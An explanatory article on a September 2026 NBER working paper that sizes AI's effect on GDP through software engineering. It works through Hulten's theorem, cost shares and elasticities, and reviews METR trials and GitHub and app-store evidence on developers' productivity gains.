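# The September 2026 NBER estimate of AI's macroeconomic effect through software engineering

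## The paper and the question it asks

The macroeconomic effect of artificial intelligence is its effect on a whole economy's output, growth, wages and jobs. Estimates of it vary widely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) collect predictions of 10 to 100 percent annual growth from people in and around the AI industry. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable guess for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and they call even that massive.

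One way to get a firmer number is to study a smaller part of the economy. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI: Sizing the Software Engineering Channel* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) does this for software engineering, the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Its question is, roughly, how much more the whole economy produces if AI changes how people make software. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit research organisation in the United States, released the paper on 28 September 2026 as Working Paper 35793. Economists circulate NBER working papers for comment before a journal has refereed them, so the paper's figures may still change.

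The four authors are Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell, Chen Lian and Andreas Schaab. Hazell is an assistant professor of economics at the London School of Economics. Lian holds the same rank at the University of California, Berkeley, and is a faculty research fellow of the NBER. His CV listed the paper under its present title on 3 June 2026. The *Andreas Schaab* page on AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, places Schaab at Berkeley, while the *Andreas Schaab* entry on RePEc, a database of economics research, places him at Columbia University's business school. The RePEc entry may be old, because economists have to update their own entries. Hazell and Lian have a background in macroeconomics and have written mostly about inflation, wages and monetary policy.

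### Why software engineering

An estimate for the whole economy needs an assumption about every kind of work that AI might affect, and the result depends mostly on those assumptions. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula, but they reach very different conclusions because their inputs differ.

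In software engineering, economists can replace some of those assumptions with measurements. Programmers took up AI early and in large numbers. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software engineering as the profession where AI's capabilities are furthest along and adoption has been exceptionally rapid. The rest of the economy is well behind. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve and found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

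Programmers also leave more detailed records of their work than people in most professions. They save it in dated batches of changes, called commits, often on shared sites such as GitHub, and researchers can count these. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes a program that its authors trained to recognise AI-assisted code and ran on more than 80 million contributions by developers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with logs of which AI tools they used. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, had data on 300 million work events from 718 firms, including calendar entries and the tickets teams use to assign and track tasks.

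Commit records show activity, though, which is a poor proxy for value. One commit may correct a spelling mistake and the next may replace a bank's payment system. A researcher who counts them equally will learn more about how busy programmers are than about what their work is worth.

The other reason to study software engineering is that nearly every industry runs on software. Hospitals book appointments with it, supermarkets order stock with it, and farmers steer tractors with it. So a gain in software engineering can reach a business that has never adopted AI. If AI makes a booking system cheaper to build, for example, a dentist who pays less for it benefits too. AI could therefore affect the economy through software engineering despite the slow adoption that Carollo and colleagues describe.

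A figure for software engineering does not measure the effect of AI generally. The profession is interesting partly because it is ahead of others in using AI, but for the same reason its results may not apply to teaching or nursing.

### Output, productivity and cost share

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a period. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting the same thing twice. When a bakery sells a loaf, GDP includes the price of the loaf but does not add the flour the bakery bought from a mill, because the price of the loaf already covers it. Software may or may not count as a final good. If the bakery buys an ordering system that it will use for several years, national accountants treat the purchase as investment, as they would an oven, and include it in GDP.

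Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a baker used to make 40 loaves an hour and now makes 50, the baker's labour productivity has risen by 25 percent. TPRI (2026), a report from a research group at Boston University, measures software developers' labour productivity more roughly, as the software produced per developer, adjusted for price changes. This matches the hourly measure only if developers' hours stay about the same.

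Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together. Suppose the bakery went from 40 loaves to 50 by buying a second oven. Its labour productivity has risen, but its TFP may not have, since it is also using more capital. If the same bakers reached 50 with the same oven by rearranging the kitchen, TFP has risen too. This matters for software because software is often capital. A firm that buys twice as much software because the price has fallen may produce more per hour of work with no change in its own TFP. Estimates of AI's effect on labour productivity and on TFP therefore measure different things, even when both are percentages.

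The cost share of an input is what the economy pays for it, as a fraction of GDP. If the bakery spends 1 percent of its sales revenue on salt, getting salt for free saves it only that 1 percent. If a country with a GDP of $1 trillion pays its software engineers $20 billion, their cost share is 2 percent, and the country can save at most 2 percent of GDP by getting the same programs written with fewer engineers. It might gain more than that from programs that nobody could afford to write before, and much of the disagreement about software is over how large that gain is.

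### A higher level or faster growth

A level effect is a one-time rise in output above the path it would have followed, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The rearranged kitchen has a level effect because the bakery makes 25 percent more bread every day from then on, but its output doesn't rise another 25 percent the next year. For a growth effect, the bakers would have to keep finding improvements.

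An AI gain worth 1 percent of GDP that arrives evenly over ten years adds about 0.1 percentage point to growth in each of those years. After that it adds nothing to growth, but the economy stays 1 percent larger than it would have been. The table compares this with a lasting rise of 0.1 point in annual growth, in an economy that starts at 100 and would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

| Year | No AI gain | 1% level effect, spread over ten years | Lasting 0.1-point rise in growth |
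| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 121.9 | 123.1 | 123.1 |
| 20 | 148.6 | 150.1 | 151.5 |
| 30 | 181.1 | 182.9 | 186.5 |

For the first ten years the two gains are nearly identical, so nobody could tell from GDP in year five which one the economy was getting. Either would be hard to detect, because a tenth of a point is smaller than the usual revisions to quarterly growth figures. By year 30 the growth effect has made the economy about 3 percent larger, compared with still 1 percent for the level effect.

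In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the United States, a 1 percent gain in GDP is worth $300 billion a year for as long as it lasts. Levels and growth rates often appear side by side, and a reader who mistakes a level for a growth rate will be wrong by a great deal. In the abstract of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the "modest" scenario adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, the "substantial" one raises GDP by 8 percent by 2030, and the "extreme" one takes growth to 15 percent a year. Spread over four years, an 8 percent rise is a little under 2 percent a year, while growth of 15 percent a year doubles an economy in five years.

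The distinction between a level effect and a growth effect is somewhat less clear for AI coding tools because they keep improving. If each year's tools bring a new level effect, the result will look like a growth effect for as long as the improvements continue and still matter. An estimate based on one year's tools will leave out those later gains.

### What belongs to the channel

The software engineering channel is the part of AI's effect on the economy that comes from AI changing how software is made, such as when a programmer uses AI to help write a payroll program. If AI helps a firm's engineers build a customer service chatbot more cheaply, the channel includes that saving. It excludes the hours the finished chatbot saves the customer service department, because those come from using AI to do customer service.

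The channel is also different from the software industry. It includes programmers at banks and own-account software, which a firm writes for its own use and never sells. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. That output includes subscriptions to general chatbots, but a subscription used to draft letters falls outside the channel because it doesn't affect how anyone makes software. Building data centres also falls outside the channel, however much it adds to GDP during construction.

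Some cases are hard to classify. An accountant who spends every Friday matching invoices to payments might ask an AI system for a script, a short program that does the matching for her. By the definition above, she is in the channel, because she has made software and AI changed how she made it (without AI she would not have made it at all). But she is not a software engineer, so an economist who starts from what firms pay their engineers will leave her out. The national accounts will very likely leave her out too, because statisticians usually estimate the value of own-account software from programmers' pay. An economist studying AI in accounting will see an accountant getting more work done and credit the gain to accounting.

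Either choice is defensible if the economist sticks to it, but adding an estimate for software to an estimate for office work may count the accountant's work twice or leave it out. As AI systems improve, it also gets harder to say whether she has made software or had accounting done for her. If she gives a system her invoices and asks it to match them, it may write a script, run it and delete it without her ever seeing any code. A growing share of office work may come to look like this.

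### Four steps from code to GDP

Estimating AI's effect on national output through software engineering requires four quantities. The first is how much more engineers produce with AI. The second is how much of that extra work becomes usable software. The two can differ widely. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports that the most autonomous tools are associated with a cumulative 180 percent rise in commits but only a 50 percent rise in the number of projects. Chen and Stratton trace part of this kind of loss to code review, when colleagues check changes before accepting them.

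The third quantity is how widely people use the new software. Here the gain can grow as well as shrink, because a program costs almost nothing to copy. A month of engineering may produce a tool for one warehouse or for every warehouse in the country, and the engineers' commits would look much the same either way.

The fourth is how much all this adds to GDP, which depends on cost shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles the code engineers write, that half of the extra code survives as working software, and that firms put four-fifths of the extra software to real use. Useful software then rises by 40 percent. If software engineering has a weight of 2 percent in the economy, the level of GDP rises by about 0.8 percent as a first approximation. If only a fifth of the extra code survives as working software, the effect on GDP drops to about 0.3 percent, even though engineers write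 code just as fast.

Even a correct calculation may not match the official figures published later. GDP mostly records things that people pay for. If AI helps a volunteer write a program and she gives it away, GDP does not rise by what the program is worth to its users, though it may rise later if some of them use it to run their businesses better. And if a firm pays the same as last year for software that does twice as much, statisticians will record a gain only if their price index accounts for the improvement.

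## The paper's estimate and the arithmetic behind it

Neither the abstract nor the text of the paper by Blumenfeld and colleagues was available at the time of writing, so none of the figures or methods below are theirs. A reader can still use fairly standard arithmetic to work out roughly how much GDP could rise if software engineering became faster, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

The calculation starts from software engineering's weight in the economy and the rise in its productivity. Those two numbers are nearly enough to estimate the effect of a small rise, but the effect of a large one also depends on how much firms can increase their use of software as it gets cheaper.

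### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the American economist Charles Hulten published a result that connects productivity in one activity to the output of a whole economy. According to Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the gain times that activity's weight in the economy:

change in ln(GDP) ≈ s × change in ln(A)

Here, s is the activity's weight, A is its productivity, and ln is the natural logarithm. For small changes, the change in a logarithm is almost the same as the percentage change. If an activity with a weight of 2 percent becomes 1 percent more productive, GDP rises by about 0.02 percent, which is $6 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion.

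Suppose firms pay their software engineers $600 billion a year and AI makes the engineers 1 percent more productive. The firms could then write the same programs with 1 percent fewer engineers, freeing people who are paid a total of $6 billion a year. If pay roughly matches what people produce, those people will produce about $6 billion worth of something else each year.

The firms could also keep all their engineers and write 1 percent more software. A sensible firm has already paid for every program clearly worth more than it costs, so the next programs it would write are worth about what they cost. The extra software is therefore also worth about $6 billion. GDP rises by the same amount in both cases, so an economist can estimate the effect of a small gain without knowing what firms do with it.

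This works only because the gain is small. A firm with 1 percent more capacity writes the programs it came closest to writing last year, but a firm with three times the capacity has to move on to much lower priorities, and few of those programs may be worth having. When the gain is that large, it matters a great deal how firms use it.

The argument also requires prices to be close to costs and the economy's total labour and capital to stay the same. The theorem therefore leaves out any extra software capital that firms build up over the years because software has become cheaper.

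### Choosing the weight and the gain

The right weight, s, depends on what AI makes more productive. If AI saves only engineers' time, s is their share of costs. If it also saves managers' time, computers and office space, s should include spending on those too.

Weights based on all spending correctly add up to more than 100 percent across an economy. For example, suppose an economy produces only bread, worth $100, and the bakery buys $30 of flour from a mill. GDP is $100. If the bakery needs 1 percent less of everything, including flour, to make the same bread, the economy saves $1. If the mill also needs 1 percent less of everything to make its flour, the economy saves another 30 cents. The bakery therefore has a weight of 100 percent and the mill has a weight of 30 percent.

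The productivity figure, A, needs to cover an engineer's whole job. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with teammates. If this developer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code (an invented figure), doubling her coding speed cuts the coding to 8 hours and the week's work to 32, so she can produce 25 percent more in a full week. Even if the code took no time, the rest of the job would take 24 hours and her output would rise by only 67 percent. An economist who put a 100 percent gain into Hulten's formula because she codes twice as fast would overstate the effect on GDP several times over.

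A gain in output per engineer also doesn't include what firms spend on AI. If they spent $20,000 a year for each of 2.5 million engineers, the total would be $50 billion, or about 0.17 percent of a $30 trillion GDP. Any part of that spent on electricity, chips and other resources that could be used elsewhere must be subtracted from the gain. Subtracting the full amount would remove less than a tenth of a gain of 2 percent of GDP, but about a third of a gain of 0.5 percent.

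### The weight of US software engineering

According to TPRI, the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026. Their cost share is that number times the average cost of employing one, divided by GDP. The table shows this share for a GDP of $30 trillion and four illustrative costs per developer, which include salary, benefits and payroll taxes.

| Average yearly cost of a developer | Total cost | Share of GDP |
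| --- | --- | --- |
| $120,000 | $300 billion | 1.0% |
| $150,000 | $375 billion | 1.25% |
| $200,000 | $500 billion | 1.7% |
| $240,000 | $600 billion | 2.0% |

The 2 percent weight in the previous section's example therefore implies an average cost of $240,000 per developer, which seems high for pay alone. The weight is easier to defend if it covers software engineering generally, since people with other job titles also test, design and maintain programs, and firms spend money on more than pay. Official statistics on pay by occupation would narrow the range, but someone would still have to decide which occupations to count.

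The weight also changes over time. TPRI reports that the number of developers has grown by more than 400,000 since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. If pay per developer has kept pace with GDP, the weight was about a sixth lower in 2022 than now.

The results below are close to proportional to the weight, so readers who think 2 percent is too high can scale them down. Using 1 percent instead would cut them all by about half.

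### A worked illustration

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that commits rose 180 percent, but releases, the versions of a program that go out to users, rose only 30 percent. These two figures are convenient for an illustration because they measure the effect of the same tools at different stages of production.

A 30 percent gain means that A rises from 1 to 1.3, and a 180 percent gain means that it rises to 2.8. With a weight of 2 percent, Hulten's formula gives:

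0.02 × ln(1.3) = 0.02 × 0.262 = 0.005, or about 0.5 percent of GDP

0.02 × ln(2.8) = 0.02 × 1.030 = 0.021, or about 2.1 percent of GDP

In a $30 trillion economy, a level effect of 0.5 percent is about $160 billion a year, and one of 2.1 percent is about $620 billion.

The theorem applies to small gains, so a gain of 180 percent has to be treated as a long series of them. Raising A from 1 to 1.01 makes engineers 1 percent more productive, but raising it from 2.79 to 2.80 makes them only about a third of a percent more productive. Logarithms account for this difference. Multiplying 2 percent by 180 percent ignores it and gives 3.6 percent, which is far too high. The choice of method matters little when the gain is small. In the previous section's example, a 40 percent rise in useful software adds 0.8 percent to GDP by plain multiplication and 0.7 percent with logarithms.

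### When software has to work with other things

This use of logarithms assumes that the weight stays at 2 percent, meaning that engineers' share of the economy's income doesn't change even as they become almost three times as productive. The share may stay constant, but there is no particular reason to expect it to.

Whether the weight changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input replaces another. If the elasticity between software engineering and everything else is exactly one, the weight stays constant and Hulten's formula holds for large gains as well as small ones. If it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. A haulage firm with better route-planning software can save some fuel and drivers' time, but it still needs lorries and drivers, which more software can't replace. If the elasticity is above one, firms can use software in place of many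 other things, and they spend a larger share of their money on it as it gets cheaper.

Economists usually write this as a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. If output starts at 1 and the quantities of all inputs stay fixed, then after the gain:

output = ((1 − s) + s × A^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

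output = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/A)

With the 30 percent gain, output is 1 / (0.98 + 0.02/1.3) = 1.0046, a rise of about 0.5 percent. With the 180 percent gain, it is 1 / (0.98 + 0.02/2.8) = 1.0130, a rise of about 1.3 percent. If engineers became infinitely productive, s/A would fall to zero and output would be 1/0.98, a rise of only about 2.0 percent.

The table adds a tenfold gain and an elasticity of 2. The weight is 2 percent in every case.

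| Gain in engineers' output | Rise in GDP, elasticity 0.5 | Rise in GDP, elasticity 1 | Rise in GDP, elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 180% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 900% (tenfold output) | 1.8% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | no limit | no limit |

With a 30 percent gain, the elasticity hardly matters, so measuring the gain is more useful. With a 180 percent gain, the gain and the elasticity matter about equally. For example, at an elasticity of 0.5, raising the gain from 30 to 180 percent adds 0.8 percentage point to GDP, and then raising the elasticity to one adds another 0.8 point.

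The elasticity matters much more for a tenfold productivity gain. Depending on its value, GDP rises by 1.8 to 8.8 percent, and measuring engineers' speed more exactly would do almost nothing to narrow that range. At the low elasticity, a hundredfold gain would add little more to GDP than a tenfold one, because the tenfold gain already achieves nearly all of the maximum 2 percent increase.

### What an elasticity of 0.5 means

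A simple example shows where the ceiling of 2 percent comes from. Suppose a country has 100 workers, two of them software engineers, and always needs software and everything else in the same proportions. AI makes the engineers 2.8 times as productive. The old amount of software now takes only 0.7 of an engineer, so 98.7 workers can produce what 100 did before. If the spare 1.3 workers spread across the economy, output rises by 1.3 percent. If software needed no engineers, both could do other work and output would rise by 2 percent.

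This is algebraically identical to the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, so it gives the same results, although the two descriptions sound different. In the formula, the engineers stay in their jobs and produce software that the economy can make only limited use of, whereas in the country of 100 workers they move to other jobs and nobody uses more software per unit of output than before.

An elasticity of 0.5 is ambiguous unless economists specify what it is between and whether people can change jobs. If engineers can change jobs and the elasticity between software and other products is 0.5, people buy somewhat more software relative to other things as it gets cheaper. The 180 percent gain is then worth 1.6 percent of GDP instead of 1.3 percent, and the ceiling, the most AI could ever add through software engineering, is 4.1 percent instead of 2.0 percent.

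Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in making software, which helps explain why a large rise in commits becomes a much smaller rise in releases. The GDP calculation uses a different elasticity, between software engineering and the rest of the economy, which could be much higher. Starting from the 30 percent gain in releases and then using 0.25 for the economy as well would count the obstacles inside software teams twice.

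Spending on software engineering gives a rough indication of which elasticity is closer to the truth. If engineers stayed in their jobs after a gain of 180 percent, software engineering's share of GDP would fall from 2 percent to 0.7 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, stay at 2 percent with an elasticity of 1, and rise to 3.3 percent with an elasticity of 2. A fall to 0.7 percent would be hard to miss, because firms would have to cut their total spending on engineers by almost two-thirds relative to the rest of the economy, through job cuts, lower pay or both.

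The growth in developer jobs that TPRI reports does not look like the beginning of such a fall. So far, that is weak evidence against combining a gain as large as 180 percent with an elasticity as low as 0.5. The true gain may be closer to 30 percent, in which case the share would fall only to 1.5 percent, and demand for software that grew for other reasons could easily hide a fall that small.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

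Hulten's formula is less accurate for large changes mostly because the weights shift. After the fact, an economist can correct for much of this by averaging the weights from before and after the change. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the weight falls from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. The average is a little under 1.4 percent, and multiplying it by ln(2.8) gives a rise in GDP of 1.4 percent, close to the exact answer of 1.3 percent. A forecaster can't do this because she doesn't know the later weight, and guessing it amounts to guessing the elasticity.

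The weights could change a great deal under some forecasts. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. If engineers' pay fell in proportion, a weight of 2 percent would become 1.5 percent within four years. Much of the money that now goes to engineers would presumably go to the companies that supply the AI, so a weight based on engineers' pay would cover a shrinking part of the cost of making software.

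Slow shifts in the weights can also affect growth. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, forecasts that AI's boost to economy-wide productivity growth will be strongest in the early 2030s and then fade to a permanent boost of less than 0.04 percentage point a year, which Arnon attributes to shifts between sectors. This lasting effect is tiny, but Hulten's formula with a constant weight would give none from a single gain.

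Market power is a separate problem because it affects even small gains. Suppose a company sells a program for $150 that takes $100 of engineers' work to make, and AI cuts the work to $90. If the company keeps its price and sells as many programs as before, the economy saves $10 of work on each, which goes to the company's owners as profit. The formula measures this gain correctly. But if the company lowers its price to $140 and sells one more program, the buyer gets something worth about $140 to him that takes only $90 of work to make. The $50 difference is a gain to the economy that a cost share doesn't capture.

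Software is especially prone to this, because nearly any price is above the cost of another copy. The error can also go the other way. A company that used AI to drive out its competitors might raise prices, and people would then give up programs worth more to them than they cost to make.

New products are probably the most serious problem for the formula. A farm might gain $20,000 from a program made for its own fields and machines. If the program would cost $50,000 to write, nobody writes it. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, the farm buys it and is $10,000 better off. But spending on that program was zero in the year before AI, so the formula gives it zero weight and leaves out the gain.

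A high elasticity can capture some of these gains. In effect, an elasticity above one means that firms would buy many more programs if the price fell. But economists estimate elasticities from how firms responded to past price changes, which were much smaller and mostly involved kinds of software that already existed, so they have little evidence about programs that nobody has thought of yet. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applies a version of Hulten's theorem to AI in general, and states that the theorem gives the effect on GDP so long as AI works through cost savings and productivity improvements in individual tasks.

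The formula doesn't include timing either. It compares the economy before a gain with the economy after everyone has adjusted to it, which may take many years. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a research review from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists three points on which forecasts of AI's effect differ most sharply: the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people adopt it, and complementary investment. Complementary investment, such as redesigning processes and training workers, takes time and money before it produces measurable results.

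The other two points on that list fit easily into the formula. For instance, if only half of all software engineers use AI, the weight of the affected work and the resulting gain are both about half as large. Complementary investment is harder to include because it changes when the gain arrives and how much it costs to get. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman's description of monetary policy.

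### Why the formula is still useful

Economists still use the formula despite all this, partly because it needs little information. A weight and a productivity gain can both be measured, at least roughly, and a reader who doubts either can recalculate the result with her own number.

It is also accurate enough when the gain is modest. If AI has raised the amount of software that reaches users by about 30 percent, every elasticity in the table implies an effect close to half a percent of GDP, and uncertainty about the weight matters more than the choice of formula. Market power and new products could still raise the true figure, and the cost of AI would lower it.

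The formula is useful for working out what someone has to believe to make a large claim. With a weight of 2 percent and an elasticity of one, engineers would have to become more than 11 times as productive to raise GDP by 5 percent, and about 117 times as productive to raise it by 10 percent. Someone who expects a 5 percent gain from software engineering but doesn't expect engineers to become that productive must be counting on something else, perhaps a growing weight, new kinds of software, or years of extra investment, and should be able to say which.

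Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Amodei is talking about AI in every kind of work. By the same calculation, software engineering alone could produce such growth only if it came to make up a much larger part of the economy than it does now, or if engineers' productivity rose a hundredfold in one year and a hundredfold again the next.

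National statistics provide a rough check on the smaller figures. Spread over three years, a gain of 0.5 percent adds less than 0.2 percentage point a year to growth, which would be very hard to detect. A gain of 2.1 percent adds about 0.7 point a year, which economists would have a fair chance of noticing. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far. They think the recent pickup in US productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Their assessment fits a gain of around 0.5 percent better than one of 2 percent, though a larger gain would look much the same if firms had only begun to use it.

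## How much AI raises the output of software engineers

The GDP calculation requires one number for the gain in engineers' productivity, but researchers measure that gain in at least four ways: how long a task takes, how much code engineers write, how much software they release, and how much software people use. For the same three generations of AI tools, the gain is more than 1,600 percent in lines of code but about 30 percent in releases.

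Any of the four can change without the next one changing. Suppose an engineer at a pharmacy chain uses AI to fix a fault in the stock system in one hour instead of two. If she spends the spare hour in a meeting, she writes no more code than before. If the AI adds unnecessary lines to her programs, she produces more code but no more software. If she does write more useful code, a colleague may not check it for weeks. And when the chain releases an app for ordering prescriptions, its customers may keep ordering by phone.

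### Time per task

Early trials had conflicting results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reported three field experiments in which autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised productivity by roughly 26 percent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In that trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

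The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Because they chose the tasks before the coin flip, wordier code or smaller tasks could not make AI look better than it was. But the trial was a hard test for the AI tools of early 2025, because the projects were very large and had strict standards, and the developers knew them extremely well.

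METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut task times by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, though both margins of error include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI, the kind on which AI saves the most time. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

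METR's finding of a 19 percent slowdown is out of date, but METR has no reliable figure to replace it. Getting one will probably become harder, since fewer developers will agree to work without AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that are now quick but were never very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

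An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. AI lets an engineer finish her usual 40 hours of work in 25, and she spends the other 15 on dashboards. The dashboards would have taken 80 hours by hand, but to her team they are worth only as much as 20 hours of her usual work. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast, but its value has risen by only half, from 40 hours' worth of her usual work to 60.

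Even the lower answers may be too high. METR could check public results for two of the seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more, and it is confident that both overstated them. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, uses GitHub activity rather than developers' own estimates to compare three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete. The second is interactive coding agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches and approves the changes. The third is autonomous coding agents, which complete a whole task before someone reviews the changes.

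The researchers used a matched event study, which compares people before and after an event, here a developer's first use of a tool, with similar people who did not go through it. A developer who has just started a big project is more likely to try a new tool, and would have written more code anyway. So the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had also submitted code on the corresponding date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers now use AI without leaving any public trace, and a comparison group from the same year would have included some of them.

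The table shows the percentage gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for others to check, and a project is a separate collection of code.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, rounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
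| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | none | 30 |

Commits rise by about 40 percent with autocomplete alone and by about 140 percent when developers also use interactive agents. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they could not publish releases themselves.

The rise in commits seems to reflect more than initial enthusiasm. The researchers ran the same comparison for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and for Docker, a tool for packaging programs. In both cases activity rose sharply, but most of the rise faded within about five weeks. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect. Docker's effect settled at 23 percent, some of which may be real, since Docker can make developers more productive. The gain from interactive agents was still 109 percent after 30 weeks.

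These figures average individual percentages, which is a bigger problem for a GDP estimate because someone who makes one commit a week counts as much as someone who makes a hundred. If the first developer goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises by only 11 percent. Interactive agents raised commits the most among the least active quarter of developers, by 217 percent, compared with 62 percent among the most active quarter, who made about 20 commits a week. Weighting each quarter of developers by its earlier commits reduces the total gain from 180 percent to a little over 100 percent.

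The 30 percent gain in releases is the same kind of average, so it may also overstate the rise in total releases. But the researchers could calculate it only for developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, so it leaves out anyone whose first release came with AI's help. The gain also varies widely by product. Releases rose 29 percent among people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero. Claude Code may be better or may have attracted more skilled developers, and the data can't separate these explanations.

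### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. At each stage, people combine the previous stage's output with their own effort. They gather lines into files, files into commits, and so on up to a release. If AI multiplies the code but people have no more time for the later stages, each of those stages passes on only part of the gain.

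How much of a gain at one stage reaches the next depends on the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and the human effort added to it. The researchers chose the values that best fit the results for autocomplete, since it helps only with writing code. They estimated an elasticity of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for the human work of checking it and putting it together. They also found that, for small changes, a 1 percent rise in one stage's output raises the next stage's by about 0.75 percent.

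The formula has the same form as the one for GDP in the previous section, with r = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If output at one stage is A times its old level, then:

output at the next stage = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent, so A starts at 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives the right-hand column.

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain from the formula |
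| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Most of the gain is lost at the first step. Under the formula, even unlimited AI-written code would raise files by 59 percent and releases by only 9.5 percent if people's effort at every later stage stayed the same. Autocomplete had already achieved nearly all of that, so a tool that only writes code faster would barely raise releases further.

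Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice that limit. If the model is roughly right, the agents must be helping with the later stages too, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. They also increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts from lines of code alone.

The 0.25 figure is rough. The researchers call their model highly stylised, and they fit two numbers to only five results. They also assume that developers who save time on coding don't move any of it to the later stages. Some will, so the estimate reflects how teams responded in the first months as well as how software production works.

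### From releases to use

Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from four places where people download software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. In Google's Play Store, new apps recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000 after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

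Total use did not rise with the number of apps. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. The data are consistent both with the extra apps being poor and with people having no more time to look for apps than before.

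The researchers also rule out a gain from people finding apps that suit them better, because a growing share of new apps attracts almost no users. This conclusion seems too strong. If new Apple apps went from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number of such apps would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some of them could be better than what their users had before, even if total use stayed the same. Three months is also a short time for an app to become known.

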